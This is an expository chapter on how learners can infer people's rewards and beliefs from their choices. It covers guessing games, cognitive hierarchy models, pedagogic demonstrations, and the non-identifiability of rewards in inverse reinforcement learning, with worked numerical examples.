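Economists study this kind of reasoning with a guessing game. Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. People who give no thought to the others might pick anything, with an average of 50. Someone who expects that average picks two thirds of 50, or 33.3. Someone who expects everyone else to pick 33.3 picks 22.2, and one more step of reasoning leads to 14.8.

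This is *level-k* reasoning. A level-0 person chooses without considering the others, and a level-k person makes the best choice assuming everyone else is at level k − 1. If the steps continue without end, they lead to 0. Everyone choosing 0 is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own.

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran this game with 67 people for a prize of about $13 a round, and nobody picked 0. First guesses averaged 36.7. Almost half of them were close to 33 or 22, with few in between, and no more than 10% of people reasoned three or more steps. The best guess would have been about 25, so anyone who picked 0 because it is the game-theoretic solution would have lost to people who reasoned two steps.

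Over four rounds, the median guess fell to between 3 and 10, depending on the session. A learner that kept counting steps from 50 would infer that people were reasoning four to seven steps. Nagel instead counted from the previous round's average and found that two steps remained the most common number, so guesses fell because people had learned to start from a lower number, not because they were reasoning further.

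### Expecting a mix of levels

In the *cognitive hierarchy* model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) present in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, a person at level k expects a mix of all the lower levels, in their true proportions. They overlook anyone who thinks as far as they do or further. The share of people at level k is

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. This is the Poisson distribution. Camerer and colleagues chose it partly because each further step takes more working memory, so fewer and fewer people should manage the next one.

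If τ = 1.5, 22% of people are at level 0 and 33% at level 1. A level-2 person therefore expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. They predict an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and pick 26.7. A level-3 person picks 23.9, and people at higher levels never pick below 22.3. (These figures ignore the small effect of a person's own guess on the average.) So a guess of 22.2 takes two steps of level-k reasoning, but no number of steps leads to it in this cognitive hierarchy.

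Across 24 sets of guessing-game data, estimates of τ averaged 1.6 but ranged from 0 to 4.9. The estimate was 1.0 for chief executives, 1.1 for 80-year-olds, 3.0 for a group of Caltech students and 3.7 for game theorists. Game theorists may be better at this kind of reasoning, or they may expect other game theorists to reason through more steps.

### Errors that everyone expects

People above level 0 in the cognitive hierarchy choose perfectly given their beliefs about each other, but those beliefs are wrong. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, people make errors but have correct beliefs about how often others err. Each person follows the Boltzmann-rational rule and calculates the value of each action from the others' actual choice probabilities.

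The two models can predict almost the same behaviour. Camerer and colleagues analyse a game in which each person either takes a safe payment or joins a project that pays 1 if everyone joins and 0 otherwise. Suppose the safe payment is 0.4. A level-1 person thinks each partner is equally likely to join or not. With one partner, joining seems worth 0.5, so they join. With two partners, it seems worth 0.25, so they take the safe payment. People at higher levels do the same. If τ = 1.5, 89% of people join in pairs but only 11% in groups of three.

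In a quantal response equilibrium for pairs, the probability p of joining has to satisfy

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(p − 0.4)))

because joining pays off only if the partner joins too, which also has probability p. For groups of three, p² replaces p inside the exponential. With β = 5, the solutions are 94% and 13%.

A learner that ignored people's expectations of each other might infer that they dislike working in threes. A learner using either the cognitive hierarchy or quantal response equilibrium would avoid this mistake. But a level 1 person in the cognitive hierarchy underestimates how often a partner in a pair will join, while a person in quantal response equilibrium knows the true frequency.

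*Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, by Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, connects the models by letting people differ in how closely their choices follow payoffs and in what they believe about others. The cognitive hierarchy is then a special case in which people underestimate how carefully others choose.

### Unable to reason further, or expecting others not to

Someone who guesses 33 may be able to reason only one step, or they may be able to reason ten steps but expect everyone else to guess at random. The guess fits both explanations equally well. But if this person learns that the other players are experts, only the deep reasoner is likely to guess much lower.

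Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012), in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, therefore changed what people believed about their opponents. In groups of eight, undergraduates played for $10 against other undergraduates, against economics graduate students with training in such games, or against computers that they knew picked numbers at random. Anyone who can reason at least one step should guess 31.8 against the computers, which is two thirds of the average including their own guess. The table compares the guesses with Nagel's.

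| Guess | Steps from 50 | Nagel's players | Against undergraduates | Against graduate students | Against computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45–50 | 0 | 7.5% | 8% | 10% | 9% |
| 30–37 | 1 | 26% | 25% | 20% | 49% |
| 20–25 | 2 | 24% | 18% | 20% | not counted |
| 13–16 | 3 | 2% | 8% | 5% | not counted |
| About 0 | No limit | not counted | 0% | 10% | not counted |
| Unclassified | | 40.5% | 41% | 35% | 42% |

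Nearly twice as many students guessed between 30 and 37 against computers as against other undergraduates. Some students who guess lower against their peers apparently do so because they expect their peers to think. The average guess hardly changed (34.3 against computers and 35.1 against undergraduates), so a learner that looked only at averages would have missed this difference. The average against graduate students was 28.6.

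The computer games also give a rough measure of ability. A random guess falls between 30 and 37 about 8% of the time, so if everyone else guessed at random, about 45% of students reasoned at least one step. In a further experiment, 54 students each made eight guesses, for groups with zero to seven graduate students. Their average guess fell as graduate students replaced computers, although a little over half of the 54 seemed to guess at random throughout.

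These results still depend on an assumption about what a level-0 person does. *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015) uses *ring games*, which need a weaker assumption. Each player's payoff depends on their own choice and one other player's. Ann's depends on Bob's choice, Bob's on Carol's, Carol's on Dan's, and Dan's on Ann's. One choice is best for Dan whatever Ann does. A second version changes only Dan's payoffs, so that a different choice becomes best for him.

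Each person played both versions from all four positions. As Dan, a rational person changes their choice between versions. As Carol, they change it only if they also believe that Dan is rational. As Bob, they must believe that Carol believes Dan is rational, and as Ann, they must believe that Bob believes this about Carol. Kneeland assumed that people who don't reason far enough to be affected by the change make the same choice in both versions. Of the participants, 93% were rational, 71% also believed that others were rational, 44% also believed that others believed this, and 22% went at least one step further.

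Someone who changes their choice as Carol but not as Bob may be unable to reason further, or may doubt that others can. When they play against themselves, they have no reason for that doubt. In an online experiment where people played ring games against both themselves and others, about three quarters of those classified as level-k reasoners reached the same depth either way, so their depth seems to have been limited by their own ability. But Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020), in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games*, warn that the choice of game can affect how deeply a person seems to reason.

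People can also reason more steps ahead when they have more to gain. In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2016) had pairs of people each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens, with a bonus of 20 tokens for naming exactly one less than the other person. Each step of reasoning leads one number lower. Raising the bonus to 80 tokens doesn't change these steps, but it gives people more reason to take them. Participants named lower numbers when the bonus was larger and when they thought their opponent was more sophisticated.

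A larger bonus may lead people to think harder and to expect others to think harder too. Camerer and colleagues make this point about their guessing-game data, where the estimate of τ was about twice as high for stakes of $4 as for stakes of $1, though only 14 people played for the higher stakes. Either effect could cause a learner that measures someone's level in a low-stakes game to underestimate their level in a salary negotiation.

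Calford and Chakraborty studied a four-person game in which players move in turn and each can gain at the group's expense. Most participants were self-interested, reasoned well about others' rationality and had accurate beliefs about others' preferences, but they reached the equilibrium outcome less than 5% of the time. Calford and Chakraborty attribute this to a mismatch between what people believed about others' preferences and what they thought others believed. A learner that modeled only the number of steps people reason could wrongly infer that these participants reasoned only a few steps.

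### Inferring what drivers want

A learner that assumes the wrong level of reasoning can infer the wrong values. Suppose a driver can merge ahead of another car or wait. Waiting is worth 0. Merging is worth 1 if the other car slows down and −C if it doesn't, where C measures how much the driver minds a near miss. The driver expects the other car to slow down, so with β = 1 the driver merges 73% of the time, however large C is. A learner that assumes the driver expects the other car not to slow down can explain the 73% only by setting C to −1, which means that the driver enjoys near misses.

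In *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) infer drivers' rewards and reasoning levels together. Their level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary objects and chooses the action with the largest immediate reward. A level-k driver expects the others to be at level k − 1 and chooses by the Boltzmann-rational rule. The learner starts with equal probabilities for all the levels it considers and updates them by Bayes' rule after each action. It then adjusts its estimates of the weights each driver gives to progress, comfort and safety so that the recorded actions become more probable, and repeats the process.

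Tian and colleagues trained this learner on 30 recordings of real drivers merging, then tested it on 15 others. They compared it with a learner that assumes everyone reasons exactly one step, and with one that treats each driver as responding to a known path of the other car.

| Learner | Correct on who yields | Average distance from real paths (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Infers levels | 93% | 10.86 |
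| Everyone reasons one step | 73% | 17.38 |
| Other car's path is known | 60% | 24.02 |

With so few test cases, the gap between 93% and 73% comes to about three merges out of 15.

The two learners also inferred different values for the drivers. The one that inferred levels estimated that merging drivers balance progress, comfort and safety, while drivers already in the lane care more about progress and comfort than safety. The one that assumed one step of reasoning estimated that both kinds of driver care mainly about safety and comfort. Tian and colleagues consider the first result, which came from their own method, more plausible because drivers with right of way tend to leave safety to those without it. But the drivers' true values are unknown. The method did recover rewards well for simulated drivers, who reasoned exactly as it assumed.

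Tian and colleagues keep each driver's level fixed during a merge, although they noticed that drivers sometimes seem to compete for an advantage at the start. Kim and colleagues let planning depth vary, but they use the term for how far ahead someone looks, not how many steps they reason about others.

### Acting or teaching

People may behave differently when they know that a learner is watching. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a person who makes two items of office supplies in front of a robot. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to this person and a staple 0.48. Someone who ignored the robot would make two paperclips. If the robot started with no idea of the person's preferences, it would respond by making 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead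 makes one of each, they give up 0.04 but show the robot that the two are worth about the same, so the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

A learner that takes such behaviour at face value would infer that the person values the two equally, which is close enough here. But a learner can also go wrong by assuming that someone is teaching when they are not. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of someone walking along a pavement beside some grass. The learner starts with even odds that walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, someone who is just trying to get somewhere uses the grass half the time, while someone who is teaching always uses it. The person stays on the pavement. A learner that assumes they are just walking puts the probability that the grass is forbidden at 2/3, while one that assumes they are teaching puts it at 1.

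Milli and Dragan prove that when the person and the learner share a goal, wrongly assuming that the person is teaching is at least as costly as wrongly assuming that they aren't. The proof needs only two comparisons:

- Suppose the learner assumes the person is just acting. A person who teaches this learner does at least as well as one who just acts, provided that their teaching doesn't make things worse.
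- Suppose the person really is just acting. A learner that assumes so does at least as well as one that looks for lessons, because its response is the best one to that behaviour.

They then used data from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the participant 2 points, and the learner had to work out which were safe. Some participants earned money only for their own points. Others knew that another person would learn from their route, and also earned money for that person's points. As expected from the proof, wrongly assuming that people were teaching was a worse mistake than wrongly assuming that they were just acting. Even with people who were trying to teach, the learner that assumed they were just acting did slightly better than the one that assumed they were teaching, although this difference could be due to chance.

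Part of the reason may be that people don't always teach as the model predicts. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people who had a reason to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the learner that assumed teaching became about ten percentage points less accurate, while the other learner's accuracy hardly changed. But this drop was too small to explain the result with real people, and giving the learner a more accurate model of how people mix acting and teaching didn't help.

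A model that predicts people's actions better can be worse for inferring what they want. Milli and Dragan give an example with two possible reward functions and nine observed actions. One model makes the actions four times as probable as the other does, but the product of the probabilities it gives to the true reward functions is lower, at 0.125 compared with 0.148. The less predictive model underestimates how often people take an action that only one of the reward functions leads to. This hurts its predictions, but a learner using it still identifies a person's reward function with certainty whenever that person takes the action.

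## Different rewards that produce the same behaviour

A better model of how people plan can't by itself show what they want. Suppose a learner has an exact model of a person's planning, including their beliefs, discount factor γ and rationality parameter β, and enough data to determine the probability of every action in every state. Many reward functions still fit the behaviour perfectly, because the person's choices depend on the total value of each action, and the data don't reveal how much of that value comes now and how much comes later.

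### Moving reward between steps

When β is known, the commuter's choices show how much better the bus is than the train, but not how much either is worth. The same is true in every state of a longer task. If π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s, then

ln(π(a | s)/π(a′ | s)) = β(Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′))

Subtracting a number h(s) from the value of every action in state s doesn't change the differences between those values, and h(s) can vary from state to state.

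Whatever numbers we choose for h, this reward function produces the shifted values:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

where E[h(s′)] is the average of h over the possible next states. The values in the next state are now lower by h(s′), which on its own would reduce the value of action a by γE[h(s′)]. The second term makes up for this exactly. The third term then lowers the value of every action in s by the same amount, h(s), so the person chooses as before.

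Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this kind of transformation, called *reward shaping*, in 1999. It leaves the best policies unchanged, a property called *policy invariance*. If the task can end, h has to be 0 in the final states, because otherwise the transformation could make one ending look better than another.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows how much of the reward function a policy leaves undetermined. With 100 states and four actions in each, there are 400 unknown rewards. The four probabilities in each state have to add up to 1, so the policy provides only 300 independent numbers. That leaves 100 free numbers, the values of h. Watching the person for longer wouldn't help the learner choose between the resulting reward functions.

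### A reward copied from the behaviour

Rawat and Rust point out that, with β = 1, the reward r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) fits any policy π and requires no planning. This works for the *maximum-entropy* planner, which follows the softmax formula but also values having several options, like the commuter who expects fresh preference shocks. Under this reward every state is worth exactly 0, so the future doesn't affect choices, and the planner takes each action with the probability the learner observed.

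For the ordinary Boltzmann-rational planner, we also have to subtract the logarithm of the most likely action's probability in each state from the logarithm of each action's probability. The commuter who takes the bus on 80% of mornings then gets 0 for the bus and −1.39 for the train, and the smoker gets 0 for smoking and about −4.3 for not smoking. This reward function only restates what the person does, but no other can fit the data better. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that a learner has found the right reward.

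### When the road is rerouted

These differences don't matter if the learner only has to predict what the person will do in the same circumstances, but they can matter a great deal when circumstances change.

Suppose a driver can take road a to town X or road b to town Y, where the trip ends. Let γ = β = 1. The driver takes road a 73% of the time, which means that it is worth 1 more than road b. Here are two explanations:

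- Arriving in X is worth 1, and nothing else is worth anything.
- Driving along road a is worth 1, perhaps for the view, and X is worth nothing.

The second reward function is the first one after shaping, with h = 1 in X and 0 everywhere else. If the authorities reroute road a to Y and the driver knows this, the roads are equally good under the first explanation, so the driver takes road a 50% of the time. Under the second, the driver still takes it 73% of the time. If a new road c to X also opens, the first explanation predicts that the driver takes road c on 58% of trips, and the second predicts 58% for road a. The old trips therefore don't determine which road a navigation app should recommend.

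This resembles the mistake of treating Alice's vegetables as an end when they are a means to good health. But in that case the learner had a faulty model of how people judge what they see, whereas here the model is correct and the data still aren't enough to determine which reward is right.

Both explanations give the same predictions for some changes. If the authorities leave the roads alone but charge a toll that costs the driver 1, both predict a 50% chance that the driver takes road a. The same holds for any known cost or payment, provided that actions still lead where they did and the discount factor stays the same. Rawat and Rust cite research that identifies important classes of predictions that don't depend on which of the possible reward functions is correct, so an economist can sometimes predict the effect of a new tax without knowing the reward function exactly.

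The ambiguity is greater if rewards can also depend on the outcome of an action. Nobody has taken road a and arrived in Y, so the reward for doing that could be −100 or 100 without affecting the fit. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Wherever the probabilities of an action's outcomes have changed, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give that action any average reward under the new probabilities.

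If rewards can depend on outcomes, the extra 1 could be for arriving in X by road a rather than for taking the road. The driver then stops getting it when the road is rerouted, and the prediction returns to 50%. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this kind of shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. The ambiguity that causes trouble is between a reward for the road and a reward for where it goes, which the learner can't tell apart as long as road a always leads to X.

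### Known rewards and second environments

Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward for one action in each state, the *anchor action*. This gives them one known reward for each free value of h. Suppose we know that the driver gets 1 for arriving in X, 0 for arriving in Y and 0 for driving along road b. Road b is then worth 0 in total. The driver's choices show that road a is worth 1 more in total. Arriving in X accounts for that 1, so driving along road a must be worth 0.

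If the assumed rewards are wrong, the data will not show it. A learner that assumes X is worth 0 will infer that the driver likes road a, and the inferred rewards will fit the choices just as well.

Another solution is to watch the same person in a second environment. After the rerouting, both roads end in Y, so if the driver takes road a 50% of the time, the two drives must be equally pleasant. The driver's earlier preference for road a must therefore have come from X being worth 1 more than Y.

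Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to determine the whole reward function, up to adding the same constant to every reward. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The person follows the maximum-entropy planner, the task never ends, and the learner knows β.
- The reward depends only on the state and the action, and is the same in both environments.
- The environments have the same states and actions but differ in their transition probabilities, their discount factors or both. The learner knows these and the person's policy in each environment.
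- The environments are *value-distinguishing*.

To state the last condition, let p₁ and γ₁ be the transition probabilities and discount factor in the first environment, and p₂ and γ₂ those in the second. Consider two functions u and v that give a number for each state and satisfy

u(s) − γ₁ Σ p₁(s′ | s, a) u(s′) = v(s) − γ₂ Σ p₂(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

for every state and action. The environments are value-distinguishing if this is possible only when u or v is constant. Each side of the equation is a change in reward that would go unnoticed in one of the environments. The condition therefore means that the only change that would go unnoticed in both is adding a constant. If no reward function fits both policies, at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

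The two road maps in the example don't meet this condition. If we subtract 1 from the reward for each town and add 1 to the reward for each road, the driver's choices stay the same on either map, because every trip consists of one road and one town. The learner can tell that the driver prefers X to Y, but not whether they enjoy driving or just put up with it. To find out, it would need an environment where some trips use two roads.

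The environments also have to differ enough for the learner to measure the effect. Suppose road a is diverted to Y on only 1% of trips, and the driver can't tell when. The first explanation then predicts that the driver will choose road a 72.9% of the time, and the second predicts 73.1%. The learner would need about 200,000 trips to tell the two explanations apart with reasonable confidence, compared with about 20 when the road always leads to Y. Cao and colleagues warn that when two environments are nearly indistinguishable in this sense, small errors in the estimated probabilities can become large errors in the reward.

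A deadline can help identify a person's rewards, much as observing them in a second environment can. If the person stops at a known time with a known final reward, their last choice depends only on the reward for that step and the final reward. Earlier choices also depend on the rewards in between, so comparing early and late choices helps to separate present from future rewards. Cao and colleagues show that this can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward for each action doesn't change over time, the person could reach every state in the same number of steps, and their actions lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states.

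### What different planners reveal

How much a learner can infer about rewards from a single environment depends on the planner. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) describe exactly which rewards produce the same behaviour for each of three standard planners, allowing rewards to depend on outcomes.

For the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy planners, two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if they differ only by shaping and by changes that leave the average reward of each action the same. All reward functions that fit the person's behaviour then rank all possible policies in the same order, as long as the environment and discount factor stay the same, so an assistant acting in that environment could safely use any of them.

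A person who always takes the best action reveals less than one who makes Boltzmann-style mistakes, because the frequency of each mistake shows how bad it is. If a driver with three roads to choose from always takes road a, we can't tell whether road a is better by 0.01 or by 100, or whether road b is better than road c. The learner can still find a best policy, but in general it can't rank the other policies. It can find all the best policies only if the person varies their choices when several actions are equally good, because a tie that is always broken the same way looks like a preference.

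Skalse and Abate also consider using the learned reward function in a different setting. After any change in the transition probabilities, two reward functions that fit the original behaviour equally well can rank all policies in opposite orders. The same is true after any change in the discount factor, unless the person's actions never affect what happens next.

A tiny change in the discount factor can matter this much because h can be as large as we like. Suppose the driver has γ = 0.9 and gets a reward of 1 for arriving in X, one step after choosing road a. Shaping with h = 1,000 in X gives a reward of 900 for choosing road a and −999 for arriving. The road is still worth 900 − 0.9 × 999 = 0.9 in total. With γ = 0.91, the road is worth 0.91 under the original reward function but −9.09 under the shaped one. An assistant that planned with the shaped reward function and γ = 0.91 would choose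 any alternative worth more than −9.09 over the road.

A prior that favours small numbers would give such a reward function a very low probability. The theorems describe the worst case and don't show that practical methods usually reach it. They do show that the prior has to rule out such a reward function, because the person's behaviour can't.

### Correcting someone's discounting

If a person keeps giving in to temptation, an assistant may need to predict what they would do with a different discount function, one that discounts consistently. In their paper on hyperbolic discounting, Skalse and Abate prove that the person's behaviour generally doesn't provide enough information to do this.

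The first row of the table gives the rewards from that example, where k = 1 and going home is worth 0. The second row gives an alternative.

| | Buying | Exercising | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Likes being a member | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A naive person with β = 1 behaves the same way under both rewards. They buy the membership 73% of the time, because buying seems worth 1. Once they have it, they exercise only 27% of the time, because exercising then seems worth −1.

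Someone who discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 would behave differently under the two sets of rewards. Under the first, the best plan is to buy the membership and exercise, which is worth 8.9. Under the second, it is to buy the membership and go home, which is worth 1. An assistant should encourage the person to exercise in the first case and leave them alone in the second.

Skalse and Abate show that for naive and sophisticated planners, in tasks that always end, the learner is again left with one free number for each state. There is no simple formula for the alternative reward functions, but we can calculate them by working backwards from the end of the task. In almost every such task, some of these functions imply different best policies for an exponential discounter, unless that discounter gives the next step the same weight as the person does. With k = 1, that would mean γ = 0.5, which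 is much less patient than the planner an assistant would have in mind. To help the gym member, the assistant would need more information, such as how much they value being fit.

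## Different beliefs and values that produce the same behaviour

The gym member's rewards were ambiguous even though the learner knew everything the member believed. A learner rarely knows all of a person's beliefs, and when it doesn't, even a simple, one-off choice can have several explanations. Suppose carrying an umbrella lowers a person's utility by 1, and getting caught in the rain without one lowers it by L. If the person thinks the chance of rain is p, leaving the umbrella at home lowers their expected utility by pL, so carrying it is better by pL − 1.

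Someone who puts the chance of rain at 0.2 and hates getting wet (L = 6) gains 0.2 from carrying the umbrella. So does someone who puts the chance at 0.6 and minds much less (L = 2). With β = 1, both carry it on 55% of days. They behave differently only when their beliefs change:

| Belief about rain | L | Carries it now | If sure of rain | If told the chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 55% | 99% | 55% |
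| 0.6 | 2 | 55% | 73% | 35% |

A learner could watch either of them for years and find out only that pL is 1.2. That isn't enough for an assistant deciding whether to pack the umbrella, because if the true chance of rain is 20%, packing it leaves the first person better off by 0.2 on average and the second worse off by 0.6.

### Measuring beliefs with bets

In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey described a way to infer both beliefs and values from choices. He started with an event that the person considers as likely as not, such as a coin landing heads. We can check this by offering a better prize for one side and a worse prize for the other, and seeing whether the person cares which side gets the better prize. A toss between two outcomes is then worth the halfway point between them, so we can build a scale of utility, u, by finding other outcomes that the person likes exactly as much as such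 tosses.

The scale then measures beliefs about anything else. If the person is indifferent between getting B for certain and getting A if it rains and C if it doesn't, then

p(rain) = (u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C))

The two umbrella owners would choose differently when the odds are known. Suppose a roll of dice decides whether they get soaked, and they can pay 1 to avoid the risk. The first pays if the chance of a soaking is above 1/6, and the second only if it is above 1/2.

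In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage replaced Ramsey's procedure with a list of conditions on preferences. Someone who meets them chooses as if maximising average utility, with exactly one probability for each event and a utility scale that is fixed apart from its zero point and its units. But this uniqueness depends on an outcome having the same utility whatever state of the world it comes in. (A state here is just a way things could turn out, such as rain or no rain.)

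### When the value of an outcome depends on the state

That assumption often looks doubtful. A person who buys little insurance against a serious illness may think they are unlikely to fall ill, or that money would do them little good if they did. If the learner allows for *state-dependent utility*, it can replace either explanation with the other without changing any prediction.

Let u(s, x) be the utility of outcome x in state s. The person values an option by adding up p(s)u(s, x) over the states. Now pick any positive number c(s) for each state, let K be the sum of p(s)c(s), and define

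p′(s) = p(s)c(s)/K and u′(s, x) = K u(s, x)/c(s)

The new probabilities add up to 1, and p′(s)u′(s, x) equals p(s)u(s, x) in every state, so every option keeps the same value. The table shows this for the first umbrella owner, with c = 6 for rain and c = 1 for dry weather, and adds a $10 prize worth 1.

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Getting soaked | −6 | −2 |
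| Carrying the umbrella in the rain | −1 | −1/3 |
| Carrying the umbrella on a dry day | −1 | −2 |
| Winning $10 in the rain | 1 | 1/3 |
| Winning $10 on a dry day | 1 | 2 |

Under both descriptions, carrying the umbrella is worth −1 and leaving it at home is worth −1.2. Betting $10 on rain is worth 0.2 and betting against it is worth 0.8. So the bets no longer reveal whether this person expects a dry day or expects rain and feels silly carrying an umbrella in the sunshine.

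News can help the learner tell the two descriptions apart, but only if the learner knows that β hasn't changed. If the person becomes certain of rain, taking the umbrella is better by 5 under the original description and by 1.67 under the rescaled one. A perfect planner takes it in both cases, but a Boltzmann-rational person takes it 99% of the time in the first and 84% in the second.

The economists Jacques Drèze and Edi Karni looked for replacements for Savage's assumption. Drèze considered people who can influence which state comes about. How much someone pays to make a fire less likely depends on how much worse off they would be after one, whereas a bet on a fire does not change its probability. Karni and his co-authors used choices under stated probabilities, which is closer to asking people what they would do. In *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, Duraj (2018) credits Lu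 (2017) with another solution, which combines people's preferences before they receive a signal with their varying choices afterwards.

### Nineteen unknowns and three numbers

Beliefs make inference harder when the person makes a sequence of choices, because the person has beliefs about where every action leads. In a task with three states and two actions, the learner has to infer six rewards, one for each combination of state and action. For each combination, the person also assigns probabilities to three possible next states. These probabilities must add up to 1, so only two of them are free, which makes 12 unknown beliefs. The discount factor brings the total to 19 unknowns.

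The policy provides one free number per state, for a total of three. In the previous section's example with 100 states and four actions, not knowing the beliefs or the discount factor raises the number of unknowns from 400 to 40,001.

No amount of data rules out any particular beliefs. If the learner has a reward function r that fits the behaviour with beliefs p, it can switch to any other beliefs p′ and keep the fit by using

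r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ (p(s′ | s, a) − p′(s′ | s, a)) V(s′)

where V(s′) is the value of the next state. The change in the immediate reward makes up for the change in what the person expects to happen next. (This ambiguity comes on top of reward shaping.)

For example, a jobseeker applies for half of the suitable jobs they see. Getting a job is worth 10, not applying is worth 0, and γ = β = 1. They may think they have a 50% chance of getting each job and find applications miserable (worth −5 each). Or they may think they have a 10% chance and find applications mildly annoying (worth −1 each). Either way, applying is worth 0 on average, the same as not applying. In the first case the jobseeker needs help with the forms, while in the second they may need someone to tell them that their chances are better than they think.

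### Assuming that beliefs are correct

Economists usually deal with this by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. The analyst can then estimate the 12 transition probabilities from records of what happened and treat them as the person's beliefs. That leaves seven unknowns, or six if the analyst fixes the discount factor in advance. Knowing the reward of one anchor action in each state reduces the six to three, which the policy can determine.

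Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong assumption. It is more plausible for a commuter who has taken the same bus for ten years than for someone applying for their first job. Suppose the true chance of getting each job is 50% and the jobseeker believes it is 10%. An analyst who assumes rational expectations will infer that applications cost this person 5, when they cost 1. The model will fit perfectly, but it will predict that telling the jobseeker the true odds makes no difference, when in fact they would start applying for 98% of the jobs.

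Psychological models sometimes make a similar simplification. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) aims to infer a person's goal and beliefs together, but assumes that the person knows the environment perfectly. A guess about the state of the environment is therefore also a guess about what the person believes, and only the goal has to be inferred separately.

### Starting from known rewards

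The learner can also infer beliefs from known preferences. If getting wet lowers the umbrella owner's utility by 6 and they carry the umbrella on 55% of days, the learner can infer that they put the chance of rain at 0.2.

Sport is a good place to try this because players presumably want to win. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study in which Anderson and colleagues inferred what professional tennis servers believe about their own serves. The state is the score within a game, the action is the direction of the serve, and the server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Knowing the rewards isn't enough, since even the small task above has 12 unknown beliefs and a policy with only three free numbers, so the study also restricts the form of the beliefs. The result depends on servers caring only about winning the game. If a player avoids one kind of serve because it hurts their shoulder,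 researchers using this method could infer that the player thinks it is a bad serve.

Duraj gives conditions under which an analyst can recover a person's rewards and beliefs when neither is known and both can change from one occasion to the next. The analyst has to see how often the person picks each option from many different sets of options, and what happened afterwards.

In Duraj's example, an employer at a job fair decides whether to hire applicants from two groups for a task. The true chance of success is one half in both groups. The employer hires less often from one group, either because they underestimate its members' chance of success or because they get less satisfaction when its members succeed. The gap in hiring rates doesn't show which reason is the true one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a success by a member of this group is worth 1 to the employer, a failure is worth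 −1 and the employer believes the chance of success is 0.4. Hiring is then worth −0.2. It is also worth −0.2 if the employer knows the true chance but values a success at 0.8 and a failure at −1.2. With β = 1, the employer hires 45% of the time in both cases.

If each employer then gets a bonus worth 2 for every successful task, the biased one expects to collect it 40% of the time and the other 50% of the time. Their hiring rates therefore rise to 65% and 69%. Duraj's results need this kind of variation. Once the analyst knows an employer's belief, they can check it against the recorded outcomes.

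The method also assumes that the distribution of what the employer privately knows and wants doesn't depend on the options on offer, and that a prize is worth the same in every state. If the employer enjoys the bonus less when this group earns it, the bonus no longer measures belief.

### Wrong beliefs about how actions work

People often misjudge what their actions will do. Someone new to icy roads brakes too late because they expect the car to stop sooner. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that such behaviour would be close to optimal if the world worked the way the person thinks it does. Their algorithm first finds the beliefs about the effects of actions that make the person's behaviour in tasks with known rewards most probable. It then uses those beliefs to infer what the person wants in a new task. The method requires the beliefs to stay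 the same throughout.

Observing someone do a single known task is not enough to infer what they believe their actions do. If they are trying to reach a particular square on a grid, any behaviour is consistent with a belief that every action leads straight to that square. Observing them with several different targets rules out this explanation, because the same beliefs have to fit their attempts to reach all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that people only mix up actions, so that someone who presses "left" may expect the result of pressing "up" but not a result that no action could produce. Both measures made the inferred beliefs more accurate in simulations, the second when the person's beliefs were not too far from reality.

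In another simulation, a standard learner that assumed the person's beliefs were correct inferred the wrong rewards, while one that used beliefs learned from tasks with known rewards inferred accurate ones. Estimating rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues note that their method could in principle work without known rewards, but say that this usually makes the right beliefs too hard to find.

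They also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. Each of the nine landing sites served as a known task. The learner inferred that people played as if the game ran more slowly than it does. An assistant then used each key press to work out where the player expected the craft to go, and chose the action that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

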